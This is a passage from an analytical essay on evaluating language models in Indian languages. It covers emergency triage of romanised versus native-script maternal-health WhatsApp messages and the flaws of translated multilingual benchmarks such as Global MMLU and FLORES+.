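| Hindi | 158 | 702 | 82% |
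| Telugu | 140 | 383 | 73% |
| Punjabi | 129 | 227 | 64% |
| Kannada | 253 | 210 | 45% |
| Nepali | 125 | 87 | 41% |
| Marathi | 253 | 165 | 39% |

Khullar and colleagues give the Hindi share as 83%, but the counts in the latest version of their paper come to 82%. They believe they are the first to publish such shares for a healthcare service.

Human annotators gave each message one of three labels. "Emergency" covers anything that could plausibly need urgent care, and "non-emergency" covers routine matters such as diet, breastfeeding, sleep and paperwork. "Insufficient information" is for messages too vague to sort, such as "I am a BP [blood pressure] patient", and accounts for 2.4% of the messages, or about 76.

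The definition of an emergency is deliberately broad. The team's instructions, printed in December, tell the model to treat any localised pain as an emergency, including headache and back pain, and to choose "emergency" when a message could fit either that label or "insufficient information". A missed emergency in this study could therefore be a haemorrhage or a sore back. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an Indian chatbot that separates crises from problems that need same-day care, which would distinguish between those two cases.

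When people labelled 200 of the messages a second time (the check with a kappa of 0.74), the two labels differed on 25. A careful nurse might therefore disagree with about one label in eight, and nobody should expect a model to score close to 100%. Clinicians agreed even less in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026), where two of them sorted 769 WhatsApp messages into emergencies and non-emergencies and agreed on 83%, with a kappa of 0.626. Those messages came from Noora Health, an Indian non-profit with a very similar service. The two papers share an author, but neither identifies Noora Health as the unnamed partner.

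### Accuracy by script and language

Khullar and colleagues tested eight models. GPT-4o (2024), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), DeepSeek-V3 (2024), Llama 4 Maverick (2025) and Qwen3-Next-80B (2025) did best, with weighted F1 scores from the high 70s to the low 80s. Qwen2.5-7B (2024) and Sarvam-M (2025) scored 10 to 15 points lower, and Mixtral-8x7B (2023) scored well below them. All eight are at least a year older than the leading models of December 2026.

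Every model received the raw message with the same prompt, which contained triage rules and a list of emergency symptoms. The team had chosen this prompt after testing four candidates on 500 messages. Each model ran at a temperature of 0 and gave a label, followed by a short explanation.

Every model scored lowest on romanised messages. The five best models lost between 1 and 8 points of weighted F1 on average when messages were in Latin letters instead of native script, and Sarvam-M lost nearly 7 despite its specialised training in Indian languages. Scores on native-script messages were about the same as on English ones or slightly better, so the Indian languages themselves don't seem to be the difficulty.

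The averages hide large differences between languages. In December, the team published F1 scores for each language, from which one can work out how many points each model lost on romanised messages:

| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 | Qwen3-80B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.2 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Punjabi | 4.1 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 16.0 | 14.0 |
| Telugu | 11.4 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 23.9 | 12.9 |
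| Nepali | 9.5 | 11.5 | 19.4 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Kannada | 18.3 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 26.4 | 23.8 |
| Marathi | 17.2 | 16.1 | 9.7 | 26.0 | 16.4 |

Hindi has the smallest loss for every model, perhaps because romanised Hindi is common online. The order of the other languages is much less certain. Marathi had the largest average loss in the December version, but in the latest version its losses are moderate and Nepali's are the largest, at up to 24 points. Llama 4's loss on Punjabi was 10.5 points in the December version and is small in the latest one.

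Small samples probably explain some of this instability. With 129 native-script and 227 romanised Punjabi messages, sampling error alone is roughly 9 points in either direction. Claude's 4-point loss on Punjabi could easily be chance, but Qwen3's 16-point loss almost certainly isn't. Different people also wrote the native-script and romanised messages about different problems, so unlike PuMVR's, this comparison is not paired.

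The mix of languages makes the overall gap between native-script and romanised messages look smaller than it is. Hindi accounts for 40% of the romanised messages but only 15% of the native-script ones, and models handle romanised Hindi better than any other romanised language in the sample. Weighting GPT-4o's December scores by the number of messages in each language gives a gap of about 7.3 points. If the native-script messages had the same mix of languages as the romanised ones, the gap would be about 8.5 points.

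English words also made romanised messages easier. In December, Khullar and colleagues reported an average F1 of 80.3% on romanised messages that mixed in other languages, mostly English, and 70.4% on those that didn't. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (2026), a separate study, compared native-script, fully romanised and English-mixed versions of the same questions. Accuracy was 10 to 20% higher on the English-mixed versions than on either of the others. A Punjabi speaker who types "baby" and "fever" in English may therefore get a more reliable answer than one who types only Punjabi words.

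### The errors behind the gap

The next table shows which errors account for the fall in F1. For each true label, it gives the percentage of messages to which the models assigned each label, averaged over Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-80B and DeepSeek-V3.

| True label | Model's label | English | Native script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 68.1 | 66.8 | 65.4 |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 16.1 | 21.2 | 15.3 |
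| Emergency | Insufficient information | 15.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 77.3 | 83.4 | 67.4 |
| Non-emergency | Emergency | 2.5 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Non-emergency | Insufficient information | 20.2 | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Insufficient information | Insufficient information | 69.2 | 50.8 | 52.4 |
| Insufficient information | Emergency | 11.5 | 28.8 | 25.0 |
| Insufficient information | Non-emergency | 19.2 | 20.5 | 22.6 |

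Most of the gap comes from routine questions. The models recognised 83.4% of non-emergencies in native script but only 67.4% in Latin letters. They labelled a quarter of the romanised ones "insufficient information", about twice the native-script rate. One person asked *8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye* (what to do and not do in the eighth month of pregnancy). GPT-4o labelled this "insufficient information", but it correctly classified a very similar question in native-script Marathi.

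A woman whose routine question gets this label may have to explain herself again or wait for a nurse. False alarms also nearly doubled, from 38 to 74 per thousand non-emergencies. A false alarm can lead to a frightening trip to hospital, which is expensive for a woman who lives far away and takes up staff time.

Recall for emergencies barely changed, from 66.8% in native script to 65.4% in Latin letters, so the models missed about a third either way. They missed nearly as many in English. A service that relied on these models would have a serious safety problem even if every user typed in native script.

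The models misclassified romanised emergencies differently from those in native script. Out of a thousand emergencies, they would dismiss 153 as non-emergencies if the messages were romanised, compared with 212 in native script. They would label 194 of the romanised messages "insufficient information", compared with 119 in native script.

Whether this is better for patients depends on what the service does with unclear messages. If a nurse reads them promptly, 848 of the thousand romanised emergencies would get attention (654 flagged and 194 unclear), compared with 787 in native script. If they go to the back of a queue, or the chatbot asks a follow-up question that the woman never answers, romanised users are slightly worse off. Anyone who deploys such a system should therefore decide, before comparing models, how quickly a person will read messages labelled "insufficient information".

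In December, the team reported that the rate of missed emergencies rose from 6.5% in native script to 7.7% in Latin letters. If the models miss a third of emergencies, these can't be percentages of emergencies and are probably percentages of all messages. The December average also included Llama 4. The latest figures are little evidence that Latin letters make models miss many more emergencies.

### Is the script responsible?

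People who type in Latin letters may be younger or ask vaguer questions, and either could produce a gap unrelated to script. To rule this out, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 453 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's health benchmark, into native-script and romanised versions for all six languages. The five models tested scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanised versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 3 points, much as it had on the WhatsApp messages.

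This is good evidence that romanised text is harder for these models even when the medical content is the same. It doesn't support the team's further conclusion that typing noise is not the cause of the gap in the real messages, because GPT-4o's spelling is presumably much more regular than the informal spelling that *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) describes. The test therefore can't show how much further messy spelling lowers accuracy.

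The gaps for Punjabi and Hindi were smaller on HealthBench than on the WhatsApp messages, while those for Kannada and Telugu were large on both. Much of the difficulty with Punjabi may therefore come from features of the WhatsApp messages that GPT-4o's versions of HealthBench lack, such as irregular spelling or very short messages.

Using GPT-4o as the translator has other drawbacks. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, and it might perform better on prompts it phrased itself. If it translated each prompt into the two scripts separately, instead of transliterating one version, the wording may differ between scripts. The English baseline avoids these problems because it uses the original prompts.

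The HealthBench labels also differ from those on the WhatsApp messages. According to *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026), the 453 HealthBench cases include 139 emergencies, 134 non-emergencies and 180 that are "conditionally emergent". A good answer to a conditional case can ask for the missing facts or explain when the user should seek urgent care. These cases make up 40% of the set, but only 2.4% of the WhatsApp messages are labelled "insufficient information". The HealthBench result is therefore evidence that a script gap exists, but weak evidence of how large it is at the non-profit.

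The team's other check used the WhatsApp messages themselves. GPT-4o rewrote the romanised ones in native script or translated them into English, and then GPT-4o and Qwen3-80B triaged the new versions. If romanised messages scored badly because they described harder cases, rewriting them should not help. It did help, as the weighted F1 scores show:

| Message as typed | Version the model read | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
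|---|---|---|---|
| Native script | Unchanged | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Native script | English | 77.9 | 75.1 |
| Romanised | Unchanged | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanised | English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Romanised | Native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |

When GPT-4o rewrote the messages in native script, Qwen3-80B's score rose by 7.5 points, closing almost its entire gap. Some of that gain may reflect GPT-4o's skill at reading romanised text. But GPT-4o's own score also rose by 4.2 points, so it could evidently work out much of what the messages meant when it had to write them out first. This is probably the paper's strongest evidence that the form of the messages matters.

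The size of GPT-4o's gap is less stable. It was 6.0 points in the December version of this experiment and is 2.6 points in the current one, although GPT-4o scored 80.1 on the rewritten messages in both.

Khullar and colleagues also looked at how easily a model changed its mind. They ran Qwen3-32B on each message at five temperatures from 0 to 1, where higher temperatures make the output more random, and calculated a flip rate:

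flip rate = messages whose label changed at least once ÷ all messages

The flip rate was higher for romanised messages than for native-script ones on both the WhatsApp and the HealthBench data, which shows that the model's labels were less stable for romanised text. The team concludes that small changes in spelling can alter the outcome, but the spelling stayed the same throughout and only the randomness changed. Testing the effect of spelling would require respelling the same message several ways at a fixed temperature.

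A December measurement of uncertainty is harder to interpret. It used entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its guesses about the next token. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 5.6 bits per token on romanised messages and 3.6 on native-script ones, which the team took as a sign that romanised text confuses the model. However, English scored 4.9 bits, even though the triage models handled it about as well as native script. The native-script average could also be lower simply because that text tends to split into smaller pieces, and the rest of a character is easy to guess once a model has seen its first piece.

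### Misreading the message or choosing the wrong label

Khullar and colleagues argue that models often understand a romanised message but still choose the wrong label. In December they put this strongly, describing the failure as one of deciding on a label rather than understanding the message. Jagga and colleagues repeat that conclusion when citing the study, and it influenced the design of their own system.

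In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a question in romanised Hindi about when a child would be vaccinated. It explained that the message was about the timing of a vaccine, but still labelled it "insufficient information". Explanations for wrong labels on romanised messages also used phrases like "message vague" and "lacks details" unusually often. Those for wrong labels on native-script messages more often contained medical terms such as "chest indrawing", a sign of serious breathing trouble in a baby. But the models chose each label before writing the explanation, so the explanation may not reflect how they made the choice.

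The Punjabi errors fit the argument less well. The team describes romanised Punjabi as largely understood, but in the error check above, misunderstanding accounted for 39 of Qwen3-32B's 73 errors on real romanised Punjabi messages (53.4%). With so few errors, the true share could be between about 42% and 65%.

The two statements are compatible if "largely understood" refers to all the messages and not just the errors. If Qwen3-32B received all 227 romanised Punjabi messages, the 39 it misunderstood would be 17% of them. It could have understood most of the messages even though misunderstanding was at least as common a cause of error as a poor choice of label. A developer working on Punjabi would have to address both causes.

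Missing a few words can cause this kind of misunderstanding. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested MedGemma, Google's medical model, in simulated conversations for a respiratory screening programme in India. The model handled all the English conversations correctly, but in Hindi and mixed Hindi-English it consistently missed qualifiers such as *sirf ek hafte se* ("only for a week"). Eligibility for screening could depend on how long someone had been ill.

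### The estimate of two million errors

Khullar and colleagues warn that the script gap could cause nearly 2 million excess triage errors at their partner organisation alone. The calculation is

41,000,000 × 0.56 × 0.086 ≈ 1,970,000

where 41 million is the number of caregivers and patients the organisation has reached since 2014, 56% is the romanised share of the sample, and 8.6% is the average loss of performance on romanised messages. The December version used 8.5%, which makes little difference.

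The first number is the least suitable. A health programme can reach people without receiving messages from them, but the calculation assumes that all 41 million send exactly one message for a model to triage. Noora Health has reported about 1.3 million users of its messaging service. If the partner's service is of similar size and each user sends one message, the estimate is about thirty times too high.

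The 56% is 1,774 of the 3,153 messages in the sample. The team stratified that sample by language, so the figure doesn't measure the romanised share of all the messages the service receives, though it may be close. Applying each language's romanised share to the language mix in Jagga and colleagues' sample, which wasn't fully random either, gives 52% to 55%, depending on how people type Odia.

The calculation treats the 8.6% loss of F1 as if it were an increase in the error rate. Khullar and colleagues also report how many messages GPT-4o got wrong, so we can compare its F1 and error rate directly. It mislabelled 272 of 1,058 native-script messages (25.7%) and 575 of 1,774 romanised ones (32.4%). Its error rate was 6.7 points higher on the romanised messages, while its weighted F1 was only 2.6 points lower.

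F1 falls less than recall because it also depends on precision. Suppose 95% of the messages a model labels as non-emergencies really are non-emergencies. If its recall on non-emergencies drops from 83.4% to 67.4%, as in the error table, F1 drops only from about 0.89 to 0.79. Most of the extra errors on romanised messages are non-emergencies that the model fails to label as such, so F1 makes these errors look less common than they are.

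With GPT-4o's 6.7 points, the original formula gives 1.5 million errors, and with 2.6 it gives 0.6 million. Neither estimate is of much use while the formula still multiplies by 41 million. Starting from the number of messages would be more informative. Jagga and colleagues report more than 50,000 medical queries a month at Noora Health. If 56% of those were romanised and GPT-4o triaged them as typed, one would expect roughly 1,900 extra wrong labels a month. Judging by the error table, most of these would be routine questions labelled "insufficient information", and few would be missed emergencies.

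### Rewriting only the doubtful messages

Rewriting romanised messages in native script raised F1, but when Khullar and colleagues normalised every message this way before triage, GPT-4o found fewer of the emergencies. Its recall fell even on messages that users had typed in native script.

Those messages had no script problem to fix, so the rewriting must have done some harm. A model that tidies a message may soften a symptom or drop a detail that made it urgent. Translating native-script messages into English also lowered weighted F1, by 0.6 points for GPT-4o and 3.1 for Qwen3-80B. Romanised messages carry another risk. Kumar and colleagues found that converting them back to native script means resolving ambiguous spellings, and if the software picks the wrong word, the triage model never receives the original.

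The lower recall on romanised emergencies may have another cause. The models dismissed native-script emergencies more often than romanised ones (21.2% against 15.3%). Rewriting a message could make a model more confident in its reading and so more likely to label the message routine. That would help with the many questions about diet and sleep, and could raise overall F1 even as the model missed more emergencies.

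The team proposes a remedy it calls uncertainty-based selective routing. The model first triages each message as the user typed it. If it seems uncertain, it triages the message again with the text normalised. This leaves most native-script messages unchanged and takes less processing than normalising every message.

Based on the error table, a second pass over every romanised message that the model had labelled "insufficient information" would recheck 77% of the errors on non-emergencies but only 56% of the errors on emergencies. The rest are emergencies that the model called routine. These are the most dangerous errors, and a check for uncertainty won't catch them if the model was confident.

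Disagreement between models is another possible warning sign. The four best models all gave the same label to 66.5% of native-script messages and 56.8% of romanised ones. A service that sent a nurse every message the models disagreed on would send about 43% of its romanised messages, which might be too many to be practical.

Jagga and colleagues chose a different design for Noora Health. Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) translates every message into English, and a model then identifies which symptoms from a clinician-written list appear in the message. The list includes romanised phrases such as *bachcha move nahi kar raha* ("the baby isn't moving"). Fixed rules, also written by clinicians, determine whether the symptoms amount to an emergency, and nurses make the final decision.

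On 427 test messages, this system found 81.0% of the emergencies, compared with 56.5% for the earlier version, in which a model worked from a plain list of danger signs. Most of the improvement came from the clinicians' rules, since adding them to the earlier model's prompt raised recall to 83.7%. That 27-point gain is far larger than the 1.4-point difference in emergency recall between scripts in the other study, although the two studies used different messages and models. A service that wants to miss fewer emergencies should probably write down its clinicians' rules before it tries to improve how its system handles different scripts.

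The Noora Health results don't show whether translating everything is safe, because every version of the system read the same translations. The test also included only 40 Punjabi messages, 11 of them emergencies. The new system caught 8 of the 11, and the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 45% to 100%.

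## Translated test questions compared with locally written ones

Patients wrote the messages in the maternal-health study, but many multilingual benchmarks use questions translated from English. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks in October. Some bundle several smaller tests, so the team split the benchmarks into 242 datasets covering 219 languages, then counted each dataset once for every language it covers. Of these dataset-language pairs, 56% were translated from English, 36% were locally written and 8% were partly adapted.

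Counting this way gives extra weight to translated tests, since a team can translate one English test into dozens of languages. If each dataset counts once, 53% are original and 35% are translations from English, with the rest adapted or mixed. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, found a similar pattern in 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024, of which 61.4% used no translation. So most new tests are original, but the tests available in a given language are more likely to be translated. In the audit's lowest resource class, only about 20% of instances were locally written.

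The audit team had Claude Opus 4.6 read each benchmark's paper and judge whether the content was translated, whether native speakers had annotated it, and whether it was culturally grounded, meaning that it fitted the place where people speak the language. The model also gave a confidence rating and a supporting passage, and human reviewers confirmed or corrected its judgements. A translated test can count as grounded if someone adapted it well, while a locally written test of Wikipedia trivia may not count. Each judgement covers a whole dataset, so careful Hindi questions and careless Punjabi ones in the same dataset would get the same label.

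The audit assigned each language a single script, its primary one in Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages. Punjabi therefore has the same script throughout the audit, whatever a dataset contains, so the results can't show how many tests include Shahmukhi or romanised Punjabi.

Coverage is also thin for low-resource languages. The ten best-resourced languages have tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 low-resource languages typically have tests for one to three. The paper says 36% of languages appear in only one dataset, but elsewhere gives the count as 48 of 219, which is 22%.

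### Which tests agree with users?

Wu and colleagues also checked whether benchmarks rank models the way users do. They compared 30 models' benchmark rankings with their December 2024 rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

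In Chinese, the correlation was 0.68 for CMMLU, which consists of questions from Chinese exams. It was 0.47 for a machine translation of MMLU, an English multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and 0.49 for a human translation. Wu and colleagues conclude that translating English benchmarks is not enough.

Their other results complicate that conclusion. In Chinese, the translated maths test MGSM reached 0.86 and the translated science test ARC reached 0.82, both higher than the locally written CMMLU. XQuAD, a translated reading comprehension test, reached only 0.11. A test's subject seems to matter at least as much as whether its questions were translated or written locally.

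The gap between CMMLU and the machine-translated MMLU is also uncertain. With 30 models, the 95% interval is roughly 0.43 to 0.84 for CMMLU and 0.14 to 0.71 for MMLU. This is a single comparison in Chinese, which has a vast amount of digital text, so it is weak evidence about Punjabi.

### Local and translated questions in 31 languages

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) made a more direct comparison in 31 languages, including Hindi, Urdu and Bengali. For each language, the team sampled paragraphs from its 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages. Annotators rated each topic from 1 (specific to the language's speakers) to 5 (known worldwide), and the team dropped topics rated above 3. Native speakers then wrote difficult questions with one short answer each. A second group reviewed the questions, and two more people answered them to catch mistakes and ambiguities.

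This produced 500 questions per language. Professional translators put the English questions into the other 30 languages and the other languages' questions into English. The team could then calculate what it calls the locality effect:

locality effect = score on local questions − score on translated English questions

The paper reverses the sign in one place, but its results follow this definition. An effect of −22 means a translated test would overstate the model's score on local knowledge by 22 points.

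The team tested 11 models, all now at least a year and a half old, on half of the questions. An answer counted as correct only if, after minor clean-up, it exactly matched an accepted answer. The table shows the three best models.

| Model | Average score on local questions (%) | Gap between best and worst language | Average locality effect | Range of locality effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4 | 34.8 | +0.4 | −21 to +15 |
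| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3 | 39.2 | +0.6 | −13 to +17 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0 | 48.8 | +0.4 | −22 to +14 |

The team's choice of questions made almost no difference on average and did not change the ranking of the 11 models, but it could make a very large difference for single languages. Some of that difference is noise, because each score is based on only 250 questions. Across 30 languages, sampling error alone would produce a few gaps of about 9 points, but not gaps of 20. A buyer could have used the translated test to choose between these models, but could have been badly misled about how well GPT-4o would do in a particular language.

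Apart from locality, the gaps could also arise because the question writers for some languages set easier questions. Models scored second highest in Tagalog, for example, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog questions were less complex.

The English translations of the local questions help separate the difficulty of the questions from the difficulty of the language. Bengali ranked 26th of 31 when models answered its questions in Bengali, but 4th when they answered the same questions in English. Hindi moved from 14th to 5th. The models therefore probably struggled with the languages more than with the facts. Scoring may also have contributed to the gap, since a correct name with an unlisted Bengali spelling would count as wrong.

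In most languages, though, models did better when the question was in the local language than when it was in English, by an average of 6.1 points for Gemini and 3.1 for GPT-4o. Of the questions a model got right in at least one language, even the best models got fewer than half right in both. Facts learned in one language evidently don't transfer fully to another, and the same could be true between Punjabi's scripts.

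### Questions that assume American knowledge

In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) had 200 annotators review 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject. The annotators marked 28% as culturally sensitive, meaning that they required cultural, geographical or dialect knowledge. One such question asks which statement about voting behaviour in the United States is false. Another asks about the costs of a "Mom & Pop" business, an American term for a small family shop.

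Of the sensitive questions, 86.5% relied on Western culture and only 4% on South Asian culture. The share of questions that were sensitive ranged from 3% in science and maths to 68% in the humanities. Translating a question doesn't change the cultural knowledge it requires. A model that answers the voting question correctly in Hindi has shown that it can read Hindi and knows about American elections, but a user in Lucknow may care only whether it can read Hindi.

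The team then ranked 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both 2024), on the sensitive questions and on the rest, and compared each ranking with the one for the full sample. It reports an average shift of 7.3 positions for the sensitive questions and 3.7 for the others. The 7.3 is probably the total number of places moved by all 14 models, averaged over languages, which would mean that a typical model moved by about half a place. It can't be the average per model, because even reversing a list of 14 moves each entry by only 7 places on average.

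The sensitive questions should also shift the ranking more simply because there are fewer of them. There are about 800, against about 2,050 others, so scores on them are noisier and they make up less of the full sample. Singh, Romanou and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the two sets separately. But the sensitive set can't replace local questions, because it tests knowledge of mostly Western culture in every language.

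### Can a translated test predict a local one?

Strong models tend to do well on every test, so two tests may produce similar rankings even if they have nothing more specific in common. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tried to control for this in *Gold vs. Translation*. Their October study compared translated MMLU with locally made tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. It covered 29 models with under 2 billion to over 70 billion parameters, from families such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral.

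Agreement between the rankings, measured with Kendall's tau, ranged from 0.51 to 0.89. The two tests disagree about which model is better in roughly 5% of pairs of models when tau is 0.89, and in about a quarter when it is 0.51.

For the main analysis, they fitted two regressions for each local test:

local score ~ model size + reading score

local score ~ model size + reading score + translated MMLU score

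Size is the logarithm of the number of parameters, and the reading score comes from the same-language version of Belebele, a reading-comprehension test. R² is the share of variation in the local scores that the regression explains, and its increase shows how much the translated test adds.

| Local test | Content | Kendall's tau | Increase in R² | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | University entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 0.128 | Robust |
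| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | Local exams | 0.87 | 0.076 | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | Broadcaster's quizzes on culture and news | 0.85 | 0.041 | Robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | School exams | 0.88 | 0.024 | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | Local exams | 0.72 | 0.059 | Marginal |
| DanishCitizenTest | Citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 | 0.009 | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish people and events | 0.51 | 0.035 | No reliable gain |

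A result counted as "robust" if it was statistically significant, kept a positive coefficient when the team resampled the models, and held when the team removed any one of 17 model families. The increases in R² are hard to compare across tests. For Exam-ET, size and reading already explained 95.4% of the variation, so an increase of 2.4 points accounted for about half of what was left. The larger increase for SwedishFacts could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

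Model size is a crude measure of ability, since a recent small model can outperform an older large one. The team therefore repeated the analysis, also controlling for each model's English MMLU score. The translated test still added significant information for every local test except SwedishFacts, where the evidence became mixed. The translated scores seem to provide some information about performance in the local language beyond general familiarity with MMLU.

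Thellmann and colleagues find that how well translated MMLU predicts scores on locally written tests depends most on overlap in content. It predicts exam results well because both test school and university subjects, but it can't predict knowledge of Swedish celebrities, which MMLU never asks about. SwedishFacts, which tests that knowledge, is also the only test without answer options, so its format may be part of the reason. The link with NRK was robust, even though annotators judged 75 of 100 sampled NRK questions to be culturally sensitive.

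This kind of prediction concerns the order of models and the gaps between their scores. A translated test could predict local scores perfectly even if every model scored 30 points lower on the local questions. All five languages also use the Latin alphabet, and DeepL, a commercial translation service, translates them fairly well, so it would be risky to assume that the same results hold for Punjabi written in Shahmukhi.

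### How translation can break a question

A translated question is only useful if it still has the same right answer. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), by NVIDIA and the Indian language-technology research lab AI4Bharat, describes what happens when a general-purpose prompt is used to translate tests into Indian languages. One example is a genetics question with the options R, rr, Rr and RR, where capital letters stand for dominant versions of a gene and small letters for recessive ones.

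Suppose the question asks which combination a plant has if it inherits one dominant and one recessive version. The answer is Rr. Gurmukhi has no capital letters, so a translator who spells out the names of the letters produces this:

| Option | English | Gurmukhi | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | R | ਆਰ | Wrong |
| B | rr | ਆਰਆਰ | Wrong |
| C | Rr | ਆਰਆਰ | Right |
| D | RR | ਆਰਆਰ | Wrong |

Three options are now identical, but only C is scored as correct. Even a model that understands genetics and Punjabi perfectly can only guess among them. The result would look like a weakness in Punjabi, or even a script gap, though the test caused it. Leaving the symbols in Latin letters would have avoided the problem.

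Losing a single word can do more damage. Another question begins "Scientists consider all of the following except". If the translation drops "except", three of the four options become correct, but the answer key still accepts only the fourth, so a better model would get a lower score.

Translation can also reveal the answer to a test question. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) points out that adjectives in many languages take gendered endings. An example is the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too big." In Punjabi, "trophy" is feminine and "suitcase" is masculine, so the translator has to write either *vaddi* or *vadda* for "big". The ending reveals the missing noun, so a model could answer correctly from grammar alone.

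In the same paper, Yukhymenko and colleagues criticise Global MMLU for translating questions and answer options separately, which left mismatched grammar in languages such as Ukrainian. Their software translates each question together with its answer options. Small models such as Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B scored between 0.9 and 3.4 points higher on the new translations than on existing ones, depending on the test. The researchers take the higher scores as evidence of better translations. That is plausible, but a translation that gives away answers also raises scores, so it would be better to have native speakers check the translations too.

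NVIDIA and AI4Bharat used leading language models to translate the tests, grade the translations and correct the ones that failed. Native speakers then reviewed every translation that still failed and a random 20% of those that had passed. They rejected 26.9% of the passing translations they reviewed. If the unreviewed translations are similar, more than a quarter of them may be faulty. Not every fault changes the answer, though, since a common one was leaving a technical term in English.

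Reviewers edited 82.0% of the Punjabi items they saw, the highest rate of any language, compared with 35.2% for Odia. The reviewed set included every item that had failed the automatic check, so the 82.0% rate can't be applied to all the Punjabi translations. Edits also don't always correct errors. In Nepali, reviewers edited 60.3% of items but judged 95.9% valid, while in Urdu they judged only 49.2% valid.

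### What reviewers found in FLORES+

FLORES+ is a widely used translation benchmark for over 200 languages. Professional translators made it by translating English sentences from sources such as Wikinews, and its reported quality score is above 90%. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, had a native speaker check the first 50 sentences in each of four languages.

The reviewers judged 34 sentences correct in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi (spoken in Ghana), 12 in South Azerbaijani and only 1 in Jinghpaw (spoken in northern Myanmar). Thirteen of the Jinghpaw sentences had critical errors. In one, the English sentence is about police asking protesters to move back onto the pavement. The Jinghpaw version leaves out both the police and the protesters, and is an instruction to organise the houses that were blocking the way.

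Of the 50 sentences in South Azerbaijani, which uses a Perso-Arabic script, 29 had spelling errors. Many lacked an invisible character that keeps two letters from joining. Shahmukhi is prone to similar problems with word boundaries, so a reader should check a Shahmukhi test for spelling as well as meaning.

Each language had only one reviewer, so nobody could measure agreement between reviewers, and another Jinghpaw speaker might have been more lenient. The original FLORES papers also don't define their quality score precisely, so Taguchi and colleagues had to devise their own formula, which gave scores between 40% and 76%. Even allowing for a strict reviewer, 1 correct sentence out of 50 is a very poor result for a test that others use as an answer key.

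The team also showed that a system can score above zero on FLORES+ without translating anything. They had GPT-4o pick out the names in each English sentence, such as those of people and places, and submitted those names followed by the word "dummy" 50 times. They then scored the output with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases it shares with the reference translation.

The average BLEU score was 0.29. The paper calls this non-trivial, but its formula implies a scale of 0 to 100, on which ordinary models scored about 10 when translating into Jinghpaw. Copying names alone therefore produces a very low score. The padding also lowers the score, so the experiment doesn't show how much names contribute to a real translation's score. The experiment covered only languages written in Latin letters, where an English name often stays the same. An English name copied into a Gurmukhi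 translation would match nothing, so any advantage from copying names depends on the script.

A more worrying result came from training NLLB-1.3B, a translation model Meta released in 2022, on Jinghpaw stories, dictionary examples and web text. For translation from English into Jinghpaw, training raised the model's BLEU score from 4.2 to 12.8 on other stories from the same collection and from 17.0 to 23.0 on everyday dialogues, but lowered it from 11.0 to 3.6 on FLORES+. A developer who relied on FLORES+ would have rejected the trained model even though it was better at translating everyday dialogues.

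### Why translate tests at all?

Scores on locally written questions are hard to compare across languages, which is a serious drawback. If a model gets 80% on local Tagalog questions and 60% on local Punjabi ones, the Punjabi writers may have set a harder test. A faithful translation keeps the task the same, so a lower score is better evidence of trouble with the language. For this reason, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat translate maths, science and coding tests, but they argue that tests of local knowledge and customs should start from local questions. PuMVR keeps its questions the same across scripts for the same reason.

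Locally written tests can be faulty too. When NVIDIA and AI4Bharat audited MILU, a test made from Indian exam questions, they removed more than 3,500 items. Most were incomplete, and hundreds referred to a missing figure or passage. Three models scored 1.4 to 1.6 points higher on the cleaned version.

IndicIFEval tests whether models follow instructions such as using a certain letter a given number of times, but its scoring software couldn't handle Indian scripts. For 379 items, the software silently replaced the Indian letter with a random Latin one and counted that instead, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly could fail. The locally written part of IndicIFEval contained more flagged items than the translated part.

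Models may also have seen the English originals of translated tests during training. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked for this by comparing how seven models handled original questions and paraphrases. Suspicious differences appeared in 67.9% of model-language pairs for PAWS-X, a translated test from 2019, and in none for MILU, from 2024. But the rate was only 1.7% for Global MMLU, which is also a translation, so a test's age and fame may matter more than whether it was translated. The method also works less well in low-resource languages, so a low rate there is weaker evidence that the models haven't seen the test.

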